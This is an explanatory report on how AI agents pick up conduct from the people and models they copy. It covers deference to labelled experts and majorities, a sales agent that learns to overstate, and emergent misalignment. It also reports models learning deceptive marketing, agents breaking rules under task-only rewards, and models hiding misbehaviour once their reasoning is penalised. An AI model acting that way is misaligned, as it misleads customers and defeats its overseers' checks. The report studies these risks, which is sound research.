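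The wording of a source's authority affects newer models too. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a wrong answer to trivia questions and attributed it either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The verified-source label overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20. The user's claim had less effect in most of them. The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not give more wrong answers under either label.

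Kumar and Chopra then edited the internal activity of three open models. Removing the pattern linked to wrong sources made the models agree with such sources 64 to 78 percentage points less often. Removing the pattern linked to users reduced that agreement by at most 11 points. A developer who has trained an agent not to flatter its users should therefore test separately whether it defers to documents. A product sheet marked "verified" could lead the sales agent to promise a feature that it would otherwise have correctly said the product lacks.

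Job rank has a milder effect when models talk to each other. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave pairs of models roles such as school principal and teacher, and had one model try to persuade the other. Low-status persuaders convinced Qwen 2.5 7B 25.0% of the time, and high-status ones 30.9%. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.

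Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* that researchers compared models before and after training on human preferences. The effects of status hardly changed, which suggests that they come from earlier training on human text. The GPT models stopped deferring when prompted to ignore differences in power, but the open models kept deferring.

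### When changing an answer pays

Experts are right more often than other people, so an agent that never listened to them would also make mistakes. The company needs to know whether its agent changes the answers it should change.

Let q be the share of the agent's first answers that are right. Let h be the chance that it drops a right answer when someone disagrees, and g the chance that it drops a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, dropping a wrong answer always produces the right one, so the share of right answers changes by

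(1 − q)g − qh

This is positive only if

g/h > q/(1 − q)

Tang and Lin use this as a break-even rule. When 90% of the first answers are right, q/(1 − q) is 9, so the agent must revise wrong answers more than nine times as often as right ones to improve its accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If the agent drops 5% of the right ones, it loses 45 and must correct 45 of the wrong ones to break even. The required ratio rises with the agent's initial accuracy, and at 99% it must exceed 99.

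Tang and Lin asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle the answer. Each model then learned that another assistant, a specialist in the field, had given the opposite answer without a reason. None of the five met the rule. They also ran four newer models on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts:

| Model | First answers right | Ratio needed | Ratio observed | Change in accuracy (points) |
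|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 6.7 | 1.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 5.8 | 1.1 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 8.7 | 2.2 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 4.9 | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 7.1 | 5.8 | −1.9 |
| *Smaller, separate run:* | | | | |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 8.3 | 1.8 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 9.0 | 2.3 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 8.8 | 2.9 | −2.7 |
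| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 8.3 | 11.0 | +0.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 dropped 26% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, so the specialist's disagreement changed its answers almost regardless of whether they were right. Claude Opus 4.8 is the only model above its threshold, but it changed just seven answers, four from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. One more change from right to wrong would have put it exactly at break-even. The result is good evidence that Opus 4.8 seldom gives way to a bare contradiction, but very weak evidence that it does so at the right times.

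The specialist's label caused only part of the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.6% of its answers when only asked to reconsider, 21.1% when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 23.7% when the specialist did, so most of the effect came from the disagreement itself. The label mattered much more in GPT-4o-mini, where it raised the rate of changed answers by 6.9 points and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lowered the rate of changed answers by 1.9 points and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

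Small changes to the prompt can help. On a separate set of questions, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 changed fell from 7.8% to 1.4% when Tang and Lin added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist. They also told three models to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This cut spoiled answers from 171 to 76, while corrected answers rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument, as a salesperson or customer usually would.

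The rule is exact only for questions with two possible answers. When there are more, an agent can switch from one wrong answer to another, so it has to revise even more selectively to avoid losing accuracy.

### Majorities

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 series, on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Before each model answered, six other agents all gave the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the largest model in each of five series changed an average of 23.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The average rose to 31.3% if the group had been right in earlier rounds.

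The highest figure, 47.2%, came from the opposite history, in which the group had been wrong in earlier rounds and was right in the last one. The models often rejected the group's correct answer, although they had given the same answer when working alone. Nobody had told them which earlier answers were correct. The history made a large difference for Llama 3.1 405B, whose three figures were 10.0%, 15.3% and 43.2%, but not for Qwen2 72B, which stayed near 30% throughout.

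None of this establishes conformist bias in the strict sense. When all six peers give the same answer, someone who copies a peer at random will also give it every time, so only a test with a split group can distinguish conformist bias from random copying. Weng and colleagues tested two models with split groups and got opposite results. A single dissenter made Llama 3 70B much less likely to err, but raised one of Qwen2 72B's error rates from 30.0% to 39.9%. Copying among the AI agents on the public wiki was close to random. There is therefore no good estimate of the conformity strength f for language models, and a forecaster should start with f = 1.

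The 2026 experiments changed who belonged to the majority and what the vote was for. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with one right answer, along with a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The peers' labels changed how often the models adopted it:

| Who gave the wrong answer | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Peers without a label | 13.3% |
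| Peers from the model's own colour group, blue | 16.4% |
| Peers from the other colour group, green | 4.2% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Models from the same family | 16.4% |
| Models from another family | 6.9% |
| Peers with a safety credential | 19.6% |
| Peers without the credential | 6.2% |

This is similarity bias, and it appeared even when the groups were arbitrary colours. The penalty for outsiders was generally larger than the bonus for insiders. Both effects were much larger in a classic experiment on people, where the figures were 58% for insiders and 8% for outsiders, against 32% without groups. The figure for peers labelled as human did not differ significantly from the figure for unlabelled peers, which fits the weak influence of friends in the experiments by Bajaj and Tiganj.

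A dissenter could make errors more likely. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and one outsider gave the right answer, models adopted the majority's wrong answer 21.4% of the time. A company that adds a second vendor's agent to catch mistakes could end up with more of them.

When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, the rate for peers without a label fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared. A sales agent on the phone may have to reply at once, so a test that gives it time to reason would underestimate how easily others sway it.

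Majorities can also influence a model when there is no right answer to learn from them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that other participants preferred the alternative. Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot, but it switched much more often when the prompt said the vote would count in a performance review.

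People also conform more when they fear punishment. A model has no job to lose, so if it does the same, it may just be continuing the scene as a human employee would.

Bito and colleagues also came closest to testing second-order prestige, which depends on how others treat a person. The prompt described past meetings where large majorities had backed proposals by a participant called agent_57. Four of the six models then voted with agent_57 more often than with someone who had not been at those meetings. Next, the researchers gave a different speaker a green shirt like agent_57's. Although shirt colour has nothing to do with fruit, three models followed that speaker more often than one in a yellow shirt.

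The result suggests that prestige matters, but it could have other explanations. The control speaker was a stranger, while agent_57 was familiar and had been on the winning side of every vote. A better control would be someone who spoke just as often at those meetings without attracting support.

### Successful neighbours

Success bias has better support in people than any other transmission bias, but researchers have hardly tested it in language models. The study that comes closest is *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026). Sixteen copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, searched a grid for the squares with the highest payoffs. Over 15 rounds, each copy could see every square that three neighbours had chosen and the payoff from each. People had played the same game in an earlier experiment, on different grids.

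A move counted as copying if it landed within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice. The model copied in 77% of moves with the standard prompt and in 86% when the prompt told it to start at a random square. People copied in 54% of their moves.

The model's copying had little to do with how much it earned. He and colleagues correlated how often each player copied with how much that player earned, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.25 for the model with the standard prompt and 0.42 with the random start, compared with 0.69 for people. Two conventional search programs with access to the same information reached 0.87 to 0.90. He and colleagues conclude that the model mostly copied positions without regard to their payoffs.

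That claim is stronger than the data support. The correlation compares players with each other and doesn't show which neighbour anyone copied. A player that always followed its best neighbour would still earn little if all three neighbours were in a poor area. With the standard prompt, copies of the model had few different moves to imitate early on, since they picked the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. By the last round, the average distance between players had fallen to two or three squares, so a move close to one neighbour was usually close to the others too. The experiment shows that one model copies heavily, but it doesn't show whether neighbours' success guides the copying.

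A tester could settle the question by showing the agent three neighbours with their payoffs, then showing the same neighbours on the same squares with the payoffs swapped. If the agent's move follows the high payoff to its new square, the agent has a success bias. For the sales agent, the tester could show three emails with a monthly sales figure beside each, ask for a fourth, then swap the figures and ask again.

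In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents chose which of four peers to observe and came to focus on a few of them. Higher recorded scores did not explain which peers they favored, though the study could not isolate the cause. Tang and Lin found that models respond somewhat to claims of success. When they added that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly before, all five models in that test changed their answers more often, and the increase was significant in two. In Grok 4.5, the rate rose from 8.0% to 12.0%.

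### How far the results carry to current models

The effect of expert labels has the broadest support, across several research groups and many models. Similarity bias has good support in open models that answer without reasoning first. Unanimous majorities clearly sway models, but nobody has shown a conformist bias in the strict sense. The evidence for second-order prestige comes from one experiment with a weak control, and success bias is still an open question.

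Even the effect of expert labels varies too much between models to predict from the brand. Under the specialist's label, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed more, although the prompts also differed. A verified source overturned most of some other models' correct answers but had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models tend to be steadier. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, the share of correct answers that survived both kinds of misleading history rose from 19.6% in Qwen2 7B to 57.6% in Qwen2 72B. But size and recency don't guarantee resistance. GPT-5.6-terra lost nearly as much accuracy to a specialist's bare contradiction as the much older GPT-4o-mini.

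None of these experiments on experts, majorities or neighbours included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The best evidence on these three is probably the identical-argument test, which Tang and Lin also ran on the four newer models in the break-even table. On average across those four, the specialist's label raised the rate of changed answers by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). The effect was too small to establish for any one of the four.

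Detecting an effect of that size requires a large test. If the two labels lead to different answers on 5% of the questions, the standard error of the measured effect is roughly the square root of 0.05/N, where N is the number of questions. With 250 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so an effect of 2 points could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, it is 0.5 points, and the same effect would be very unlikely to be chance.

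The test should also include actions, because nearly all the published experiments test only answers. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate 96 maps. Misleading directions lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points for Command A and 13.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, even when the models could see the whole map and all the rewards. The study did not vary who gave the directions. For the sales agent, the tester could have either a trainee or the top seller suggest an unauthorised discount, and count how often the agent enters it into the order in each case.

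## How bad conduct spreads with the people who are copied

When each top seller counts five times as much as anyone else, the sales agent overstates 38% of the time, although only 20% of the salespeople do. Any trait that is more common among the favoured people than among the rest is overrepresented in the same way, and a short formula gives the size of the gap.

### Weight and conduct

Let vᵢ be demonstrator i's *relative weight*, meaning wᵢ multiplied by the number of demonstrators. Relative weights average 1, so a person with a relative weight of 2 counts twice as much as the average demonstrator. The learner's predicted rate is then an ordinary average:

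p′ = average of vᵢxᵢ

The share of demonstrators with the trait, p, is the average of xᵢ. Because the vᵢ average 1, p also equals the average of vᵢ times the average of xᵢ. Subtracting p from p′ therefore gives the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

p′ − p = Cov(v, x)

George Price derived the same identity for genes in 1970. A trait becomes more common exactly when the people who have it have more weight, on average, than those who lack it. The formula has no term for whether the trait does harm or whether anyone meant to pass it on.

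If people either have the trait or lack it, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₀), where v₁ is the average relative weight of those who have it and v₀ that of everyone else. In the sales case v₁ is 1.89 and v₀ is 0.78, so the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.11, or about 18 percentage points. The ratio of the two averages is useful too. Since p′ = pv₁ and 1 − p′ = (1 − p)v₀,

p′/(1 − p′) = (v₁/v₀) × p/(1 − p)

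Favouring the top sellers multiplies the odds of overstating by v₁/v₀, which is about 2.43.

### Traits that cause success and traits that accompany it

A positive covariance doesn't show whether overstating wins sales or only occurs alongside something else that does, such as unusually good knowledge of the product.

Mesoudi simulates hitchhiking in *Model 4*. Each of 10,000 people may have a useful trait, which raises earnings by 10%, and a neutral trait, which has no effect. At the start, 1% have the useful trait. Nearly all of them also have the neutral trait, which few others have. As people copy high earners, the useful trait spreads to everybody, and the neutral trait rises with it from about 6% to about 95%. The neutral trait only drifts at random if the two aren't linked at the start, and neither trait spreads if there is no difference in earnings.

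A habit that slightly reduces earnings can also hitchhike. If everyone with the useful trait also had the bad habit, both would spread as long as the trait raised earnings by more than the habit lowered them. If a few people had the trait without the habit, they would earn the most, so the habit would become more common for a while and then decline.

The covariance can be split to keep the two explanations apart. Suppose a person's relative weight depends on overstating (x), on product knowledge (g) and on other things unrelated to overstating (e), so that v = c + βx + γg + e, where c is a constant. Then

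Cov(v, x) = βp(1 − p) + γ Cov(g, x)

The β term is the part of the increase due to overstating's own effect on a salesperson's weight, and the γ term is hitchhiking, the part due to the knowledge that accompanies overstating. If overstating adds 0.4 to a salesperson's relative weight, it accounts for 0.4 × 0.16, or 6.4 of the 18 points, and knowledge accounts for the other 11 or so. Sales records alone are rarely enough to separate the two effects. The company could learn more by giving the same salespeople an accurate script for randomly chosen calls and measuring how many sales it loses.

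*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the closest test with language models. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote competing pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, while GPT-4o-mini played 20 different customers. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant, they also trained each model to predict the customers' comments. The models learned from a selection of their own output, not from human demonstrations.

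| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | 1.58 |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 1.40 |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | 1.06 |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 1.14 |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, but it rose most in the model whose sales barely improved, which would be surprising if false claims were winning customers over. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing that appear together in the abstract come from different training methods. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated customers. To find out whether the false claims contributed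 to that gain, El and Zou would need to compare accurate and inaccurate pitches for the same product that are otherwise equally good.

### Several rounds of copying

Now suppose the agent takes over the phones, and its calls become the training data for the next agent. If each round of selection again multiplies the odds of overstating by 2.43, the fault soon becomes normal. Mixing in new recordings of people slows it down:

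| | Trained only on the previous agent's calls | Half of each new pool is fresh human calls |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | 20% | 20% |
| First agent | 38% | 38% |
| Second agent | 60% | 50% |
| Third agent | 78% | 56% |
| Fourth agent | 90% | 60% |
| Long run | 100% | 64% |

In the right-hand column, the first agent learns only from people, and mixing starts with the second. The rate settles near 64% because the fresh calls, 20% of which are overstated, then lower the pool's rate to about 42%, and selection raises the next agent's rate back to 64%. If nine tenths of each pool had been fresh, the agents would have settled near 41%, only slightly above the first agent's rate.

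The factor of 2.43 is the least certain part of this forecast. It came from differences between salespeople, but identical copies of one agent have no top sellers among them, so any further selection has to be among individual calls. If the company keeps only the calls that end in a sale, the factor becomes the closing rate of overstated calls divided by that of accurate calls. It would still be 2.43 if, for example, 17% of overstated calls and 7% of accurate calls closed.

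Whether overstating helps close sales made no difference to the first agent, but it determines what happens to the second. If it does help, overstating keeps spreading. If it only accompanied success, overstated and accurate calls by the same agent should close equally often, so the factor drops to 1 and the rate stays at 38%. The exception is a model that has learned whole personas, which may sound like a knowledgeable exaggerator in some calls and a vague but honest beginner in others. Knowledge and exaggeration then stay linked, and exaggeration can keep spreading even if it doesn't help close sales.

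The factor could also shrink as customers learn to distrust the agent's promises, or it could grow. *Model 4* describes a case that Boyd and Richerson analysed, in which people copy both a successful person's trait and his taste for it. Both can then become extreme, as when people copy a footballer's tattoo and also his liking for tattoos. Something similar could happen if each agent also graded the calls that the next one learns from, since an agent trained on bold promises might grade them generously.

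A constant factor also implies smooth change, but the change for a particular claim may not be smooth. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports experiments that continued training language models on text containing false statements. More false text produced more false answers overall, but a model's preference on a given fact typically stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly. When all the relevant text was false, a visible shift took only about 100,000 tokens. An agent might therefore seem unaffected by the overstated calls for two rounds, then start promising offline use to everyone.

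Finally, the share of fresh human calls may not stay at 20%. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a slowly changing world. They could find out what works for themselves, which took effort and could fail, or copy an AI, which took no effort. The AI copied the population average. In the long run people were no better adapted than if everyone had learned alone, because easy copying reduced the number who checked the world directly. If new salespeople train by listening to the agent, their calls are no longer an independent source, and the 64% ceiling no longer holds.

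Loops of this kind already occur. In May 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea from an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay that tells this story, argues that AI removes a natural limit on harmful ideas. In 1856 a prophecy led the Xhosa people to kill about 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, and the belief died with the community it destroyed. An idea that spreads mainly between AI systems can survive whatever it does to people. A commenter objected that we should expect such ideas to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. Indifference would still be harmful at the sales company, because a salesperson caught lying may lose the job, whereas the agent's lies harm customers and, later, the company.

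### Majorities and extreme learners

Conformity alone would protect the company from a fault that only 20% of its staff share. But success bias can spread the fault to more than half the staff, and conformity then helps it spread further.

Suppose every agent runs at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds it has learned. Each round now multiplies the odds by 2.43 and then squares the result. Starting from 20%, successive agents overstate 27%, 44%, 79% and 99% of the time. A tester who looked only at the first agent would conclude that the low temperature was helping, since 27% is below the 38% expected without it. By the fourth round, the low temperature has made the problem worse. Going back to equal weights after the third agent wouldn't bring the rate down, because an agent trained that way on calls of which 79% are overstated would, at the same temperature, overstate about 93% of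 the time.

Selection also moves the tipping point. The two steps cancel out when 14.5% of the salespeople overstate at the start (odds of 1/2.43², or 0.17). If 10% had overstated instead of 20%, the share would have fallen to 7% and then 3%. A fairly small error in measuring the staff's conduct could therefore reverse the forecast.

The people discussed so far were influential because someone chose to copy them. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues show in *When extremists win* that people can also dominate because they are hard to influence. They simulated chains in which each learner sees examples from the previous learner and produces examples for the next. In one population, 95% of the learners had no leaning for or against a grammatical rule, and acted as if they had seen one example on each side. The other 5% acted as if they had seen 100 examples that followed the rule and one that broke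 it. The chain ended up following the rule nearly 80% of the time.

Over many rounds the chain drifts towards the extreme, even though nobody in this simulation favours the extreme learners, because open-minded learners move a long way towards whatever they see and extreme ones hardly move. The result was similar for an even mix of two groups, one leaning mildly towards the rule (expecting it 67% of the time) and the other leaning strongly against it (expecting it 9% of the time). Their average was 38%, but the chain settled at 27%. When learners always acted on their most probable belief, which resembles running a model at a very low temperature, the 5% led to almost complete adoption.

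Conformists are especially easy to lead. Navarro and colleagues simulated 12 jurors who voted in turn, each of whom could see the previous vote. Jurors who trusted that vote heavily usually all voted the same way. When half the jurors trusted it heavily and half ignored everyone else, the outcome was close to the independent jurors' opinion. In a chain of AI models that learn from one another's output, a single model with a fixed habit could sway the others in the same way, even if it supplied little of the data.

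### When users are the demonstrators

The best-known case of a chatbot learning bad conduct from people is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day it was posting racist messages. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. It is less clear how much Tay learned from them. Neowin reported that some of the hateful posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. Tay could have produced those posts without any lasting change to the system.

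A similar failure in July 2025 involved no training. After a change to its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok copied people in the threads it was replying to and posted antisemitic messages on X. The New Arab reported that the instructions included "reply to the post just like a human". In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI said that the update had made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts, including extremist ones, and was independent of the underlying language model.

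In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how hostile users can affect training. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 labeled messages. Its error rate was 4% with honest labels and 31% when half the users were "trolls" who reversed 80% of their labels. Ju and colleagues simulated the trolls by altering paid workers' labels, so this part of the study shows only what hostile users could do. The task was also judging messages, which is easier than holding a conversation.

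The study also examined conversations between members of the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Reviewers rated 31% of the human messages as poor, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the human messages. A company that trains its sales agent on customer chats without checking them would be using many such people as demonstrators.

Users can also teach a model by approving of its answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented. Training on praise would make such answers more likely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user's votes can change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone.

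Models can learn bad conduct from popular posts even when nobody intends harm. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four language models on real Twitter posts, using one set that was short and very popular and a control set that was long and ignored. They then measured how readily the models followed harmful instructions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B scored 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the popular ones.

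Most of this harm came from the posts' length rather than their popularity. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points relative to long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, the difference was 6.4 points. For reasoning ability, however, popularity did more damage than length. The original comparison selected for popularity and brevity together, so it could not show which one the harm came from. In terms of the covariance identity, selecting for both gave extra weight to whatever short posts have in common.

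### Narrow examples and broad misconduct

The covariance identity follows one trait at a time, but since 2025 researchers have found that training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce other kinds that were never in the data. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it by fine-tuning models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as insecure computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from zero to 40.7%, and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

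These experiments used bad examples assembled for research, and no study cited here repeats them with recordings of people at work. Still, the results suggest that someone who forecasts only the agent's overstatements could miss much of the damage. An agent that learned to exaggerate on sales calls might also conceal a billing error.

Researchers disagree about how far such misconduct spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that it depends strongly on how closely a new question resembles the bad training data, as measured in the original model's internal representations. Bad behaviour tended to decrease with distance from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. On this evidence, the sales agent is more likely to mislead a customer about a refund than to give dangerous medical advice. Li and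 colleagues also report that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona, which counts against the theory that a pushy remark makes the whole Assistant more like a pushy salesperson, or at least against using that theory to explain every case.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misconduct separately, because models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A company that compared two agents by a single score could treat one that lies about prices as equivalent to one that insults customers.

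Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect, *subliminal learning*. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes picked up the obsession. Because the teacher was a model, the experiment is no evidence that a salesperson could pass on dishonesty through, say, a list of prices. It is more relevant to the later rounds of the sales case, in which agents learn from agents. Deleting every overstated call from one agent's output might not stop the next agent from picking up the tendency to overstate.

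*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. If that is right, the risk depends on how a company trains its agents. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

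### Conduct learned from people and then lost

Good conduct can spread from people in the same way, and later training can erase it. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that must repeatedly choose between completing its task and obeying a rule. At first, humans decide which choice to reward, and the agent learns their judgement by counting. Brennan and colleagues call this *socialization*. The agent then moves to a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether it finished the task. For the sales agent, this could be a simulator that gives points for closed deals.

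Suppose humans have rewarded obeying the rule H times and never rewarded breaking it, and the scorer has since rewarded breaking it n times. If the agent started with no leaning either way, its chance of breaking the rule is

(1 + n)/(2 + H + n)

The agent therefore breaks the rule half the time once n reaches H. Deeper socialization takes proportionally longer to undo. The first violation arrives much sooner:

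| Times humans rewarded obeying the rule | Task-only rewards until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Task-only rewards until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column grows only with the square root of H, because small chances add up. After 1,000 human rewards, each task-only reward raises the chance of a violation by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the agent faces the accumulated chance each time it acts. A company also runs many copies, and with 100 of them acting at once, the 37 in the bottom row falls to 4.

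All this assumes an agent that never forgets. If the agent instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, seven task-only rewards are enough to reverse its conduct, however long humans trained it. Brennan and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks. A network that kept training on its whole history broke rules 12% of the time after about 21 task-only rewards in each situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four.

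Nobody has yet shown this in a language model, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test it. Their agent also learns from rewards instead of copying people. Still, their model shows a risk that people would miss if they reviewed only the demonstrators. A company could choose honest salespeople and train an agent on their calls, but the agent could then lose that honesty in a final round of practice scored only by sales.

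### Whether later training repairs copied faults

Most agents go through further training after they imitate people. If that training removes bad habits, the choice of whom to copy matters mainly for skill, and a developer might not worry much about the demonstrators' conduct.

The arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose human evaluators prefer the accurate reply to the overstated one in 12 of every 17 comparisons, and the developer trains on their preferences with β = 1 (the strength of the penalty, not the β of the covariance split). The odds of overstating fall by a factor of 2.4, which takes the agent from 38% back to about 20% and so cancels one round of favouring the top sellers. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, human rewards can also undo task-only training, but it takes about as many of them as there were task-only rewards, so longer bad training takes more to correct.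 Practising on past training can preserve bad conduct as well as good. When task-only training came first, the network that practised on its whole history recovered much more slowly than the one that forgot.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that understanding why narrow training generalises could help models learn safety features that generalise well. A few examples of honest selling might then improve the agent's conduct in other tasks too.

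Experiments so far have partly repaired the damage. After training Llama 3 on the short, popular posts, Xing and colleagues gave it ordinary instruction training with 4.8 times as much text. Its risk score remained 17.4 points worse than the original model's. The instruction training used general-purpose examples, though, and training aimed at refusing harmful requests might have closed the gap. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers instead pushed its internal activity towards honesty while it answered. Its honesty score rose well above where it had started, to between 74.6% and 79.4%, but it still gave misaligned answers 21% to 24% of the time, which a developer who checked only honesty would have missed.

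Penalising a model for a visible fault can also teach it to hide the fault. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving and hid it.

The main weakness of later correction is that evaluators miss some bad conduct. Suppose half of the agent's overstatements are blatant and half are subtle enough that evaluators mistake them for accurate replies. The same ratings then reduce only the blatant half, and the overall rate falls from 38% to 30% instead of 20%. About 70% of the remaining overstatements are subtle, so the next group of evaluators will find fewer to correct.

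## Estimating demonstrators' skill from their data

Later training corrects only the faults that evaluators notice, so a company may prefer to give weak demonstrators less weight from the start. But usually nobody has graded the demonstrators. Some algorithms try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the recordings alone, provided the company has kept track of who made each one. Others grade a recording by how well an agent performs after learning from it.

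### Treating mistakes as noise

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called ILEED. It assumes that there is one best way to act and that weak demonstrators depart from it at random. If there are K possible actions and demonstrator i has skill ρᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, then

chance that i takes an action = ρᵢ × (chance that the best policy takes it) + (1 − ρᵢ)/K

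A person with a skill of 1 acts exactly as the best policy would, and a person with a skill of 0 picks actions at random. ILEED is given neither the skills nor the best policy, so it searches for the combination of the two that makes the recorded actions most probable. This can work because people tend to make the same good choices, while their random mistakes vary. If every skill is 1, ILEED becomes plain behaviour cloning.

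In one test, nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. On a grid with moving obstacles, an agent trained with ILEED scored 0.91, where the maximum was about 1, compared with 0.18 for behaviour cloning. The gains were smaller when the demonstrators were real people controlling a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixtures of better and worse operators, the success rate averaged 66.4% with ILEED and 61.6% with the best cloning method. On the full dataset, both reached 78.0%. ILEED also ranked five groups of chess players in the right order from their endgames, although its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

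Salespeople's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose six of ten sellers always tell customers that the product works offline, and the other four always say, correctly, that it doesn't. ILEED can treat the six as experts and the four as guessing, or the other way round. A seller who guesses between the two replies would give each of them half the time. With ten calls per seller, the data are about a million (2²⁰) times more probable if the six are the experts than if the four are, so ILEED would treat the six who are wrong as the experts.

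### Guessing who acted

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption that mistakes are random. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats each person's recordings as a mixture of good and poor actions, and the poor ones can follow a pattern of their own. Demonstrator i's *expertise level*, αᵢ, is the share of that person's actions that are good:

pattern of i's actions = αᵢ × (good pattern) + (1 − αᵢ) × (poor pattern)

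Everyone shares the same two patterns and differs only in the proportions.

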